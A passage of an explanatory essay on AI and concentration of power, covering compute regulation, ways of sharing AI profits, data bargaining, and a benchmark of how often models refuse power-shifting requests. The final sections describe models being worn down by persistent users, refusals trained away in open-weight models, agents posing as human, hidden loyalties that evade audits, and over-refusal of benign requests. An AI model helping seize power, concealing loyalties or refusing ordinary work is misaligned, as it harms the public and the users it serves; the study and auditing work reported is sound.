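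Even for a monopolist, a price limit of $12 would leave nothing to pay for training the next model. A limit of $20 would leave $8 on each of 8,000 units, or $64,000 a day, and the regulator would have to guess whether that was enough. Goldstein and Salib think such guesses would be a disaster, because even leading experts disagree about how AI will improve. They want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. They also cite work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to make them try but not so much that they can't profit from success. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may already be close to that point, so even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best policy for now might be to do nothing.

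Goldstein and Salib's objection is strong against setting the price and quality of models, but weaker against separation and equal access, which are meant to bring in more competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that similar rules helped internet applications flourish by preventing the companies that carried the traffic from favouring their own applications. Goldstein and Salib's analysis also excludes cloud computing, so one could accept it and leave model prices alone while still requiring cloud companies to treat all developers equally. Neither side has measured how such rules would affect AI research.

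A government could also supply computing power itself. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman recommends a public cloud that would compete with private companies and keep public bodies from depending on a few contractors. But a public service might just buy capacity from the companies it was meant to compete with, as an American plan for a shared research cloud might have done. Suppose the government rents 1,000 of the world's 4,000 units for universities. That leaves 3,000 for other customers, and the price they pay rises from $60 to $70. Public compute eases the shortage only if it adds chips that nobody else would have installed, and Goldstein and Salib expect a government project mostly to compete for the same scarce chips and engineers. They would support one with a specific goal that private companies neglect.

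Officials who run a public cloud can favour universities that don't criticise them. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that universities, nonprofits and the government could own a research cloud jointly, which would make such favouritism harder. 80,000 Hours proposes building data centres in democracies outside the United States. That would divide power among more governments but would not necessarily give their citizens more of it.

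### Paying people or giving them capital

Equal access to models and chips would not replace lost wages. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everybody cash. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks this and other ways of sharing the gains by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the money. The table adds how the payments could end in each case.

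| Arrangement | What each citizen has | How the payments could end |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | No claim at all | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | A payment, and a vote for the government that taxes the owners | The government cuts the payment, or companies escape the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the government that holds shares on everyone's behalf | The government spends the dividends on something else |
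| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | The government seizes the shares, or managers stop paying dividends |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can shut down particular machines | Somebody takes over the machines or disables the devices |

Taxing an AI company and owning part of it can bring people the same amount of money. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year in profit in a country with 100 million adults. A 20 percent tax on that profit would pay each adult $200. If the adults together owned 20 percent of the company and it paid out all its profit, they would get the same amount. But if the company moved abroad, the country might lose the tax revenue, while the adults would still receive dividends. This difference matters even more in countries that have no large AI companies. Kenya can't easily tax the profits of an American developer,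 but a Kenyan fund could buy its shares.

Trammell and Ho explain that some people distrust a basic income because those who live on it have no work to withhold. The payments therefore depend on politicians continuing to make them and companies continuing to obey. Rich countries do support many people who can't work, such as pensioners. Trammell and Ho suggest that wealthy taxpayers keep one another paying, because each one's taxes help fund the courts that make the others pay. They think this arrangement could last, but an economic or political shock might break it.

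People could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might hand out shares anyway. Many people might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership keeps a few owners from having too much power, which protects everyone, including people who wouldn't have chosen to buy shares. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers can't.

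Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. The public could own nearly all of Anthropic's ordinary shares, for example, and still lose every vote on which the founders agreed, because of the founders' special share. Even with ordinary voting rights, each adult in the example would hold one five-hundred-millionth of the company and have little reason to attend a meeting. A fund that voted all 20 percent together would have much more influence. For this reason, Trammell and Ho say an active, democratically run fund might in some ways give people more control than shares of their own.

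But a sovereign wealth fund could also make the intelligence curse worse, because its dividends, like oil money, would go straight to the government. So it is safest in a country like Norway, where voters can already remove the government. If individuals owned the shares instead, the government would have to tax people to get the dividends, so it would still partly depend on taxpayers.

Kill switches on robots would restore something like the power to strike. If ten million people each controlled an equal share of a country's robots and three million switched theirs off, output would fall by roughly 30 percent. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that carrying it out badly would be immensely dangerous, since anyone who gained control of the switches could stop hospitals and power stations. The switches would also be of little use if the strikers' opponents controlled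 the police.

All of these schemes except philanthropy would require legislation, and delay could be expensive. When Anthropic's shares began trading, 20 percent of the company was worth about $360 billion. If its value rose tenfold, the same stake would cost $3.6 trillion, and the company's owners would have more money to oppose a law that took the shares without payment.

### Bargaining over data

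People who write, report and do research produce information that AI developers want. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that these people negotiate together over its use in AI. Information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The paper argues that AI makes this worse by extracting value from public information more efficiently, and that those with the most capital gain most. Open models may not fix this, it argues, because people still need capital to profit from them.

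Suppose a developer would lose $100 million a year if it had no news to train on, but only $10,000 if a single one of 1,000 newspapers withheld its work, because the others report much the same events. If the newspapers negotiate separately, each can get at most $10,000, or $10 million in total. If they negotiate as a group and can withhold everything, they could get up to $100 million. They could also demand limits on how the developer uses their work.

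For this to work, the newspapers have to keep developers from taking the articles without permission, and researchers need better ways to estimate what a dataset is worth to a model. The group might also be breaking antitrust law, since its members would be competitors agreeing on terms. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to promise that such groups are legal. AI developers are asking for their own exemption from the same law, and Congress could reasonably make one a condition of the other.

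The proposal assumes that developers will continue to need new human writing. If models now improve mainly by practising on problems whose answers can be checked, as Goldstein and Salib argue, a boycott by writers might do developers little harm, though they would still need reporters to cover recent events. High fees could also strengthen the largest companies. A developer with $80 billion in revenue can pay $100 million for news, while a start-up or a group that publishes free models can't. Licences that are free to everyone except market leaders, as Vincent and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem. Power would then pass to the organisations that negotiate for writers, without going through a government, but their members would need a way to replace bad negotiators.

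### Limits on what models will help with

None of these proposals directly stops a small group from using AI to seize power. Developers could train models to refuse to help such a group, and auditors could check models for hidden loyalties.

*PowerBench*, released in October 2026, tested how often models refuse requests that would shift power. Its 576 requests were of three types. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, someone else loses power but the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 requests, used as controls, shifted no power but were of kinds that models often refuse, such as dark fiction. The researchers sent the requests to 24 models, half American and half Chinese, and an AI judge decided whether each answer contained significant help. In a check on 60 answers, the AI judge agreed with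 the majority of human judges 88 percent of the time.

On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests for self-empowerment, 14.5 percent for disempowerment and 23.6 percent for power grabbing. They refused 20.3 percent of the control requests. All 24 models refused power grabs most and self-empowerment least. Refusals of power grabs rose with scale, from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society, but the models still gave some help with more than half of the largest ones.

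PowerBench's requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, so a model that helped was not necessarily helping with a coup. Taking power from someone can be legitimate, as when a citizen wants to replace a corrupt mayor. A model that refused all such requests would protect whoever was already in charge. PowerBench found no clear effect of the user's existing power within any of the three types of request. Across all three combined, the models were only slightly more cautious with users who were already dominant, although those are the people best placed to concentrate power further.

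The models were also more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power, but rose by only 43 percent for comparison requests. This could slow down a small group that relied on a large AI workforce, unless its agents pretended to be human. Both American and Chinese models were more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. But in direct comparisons of the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

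These figures describe only the first answer to a single message. A persistent user might get more help, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which seemed to reduce refusals in an early test of eight models. A plotter can also choose the model that refuses least. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent across models, so one developer's strict training achieves little if an equally capable model will help. With an open-weight model, the plotter can also train the refusals away. Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for a company to control its customers, but also removes its ability to stop them from misusing the model.

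Refusal tests can't reveal a well-hidden loyalty, so auditors need access to the model's training and internal workings as well as its answers. Several auditors would help most if they used different methods. If three auditors each have an even chance of finding a hidden loyalty, and their results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If they all use the same test, that chance may be as high as one in two.

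80,000 Hours also recommends better security against tampering, protection for whistleblowers, and training models to obey the law. Developers could do much of this voluntarily, but an AI company's leaders could later weaken their own safeguards. A government could make the safeguards compulsory, but it could also misuse them. Officials might define an opposition campaign as an illegitimate attempt to gain power, or change the law before asking a law-abiding model to enforce it. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. It suggests giving Congress and independent auditors access to the strongest models, and publishing the rules on how models should behave. A president who wanted to change those rules secretly would then have to deceive the company's staff, the auditors and Congress.
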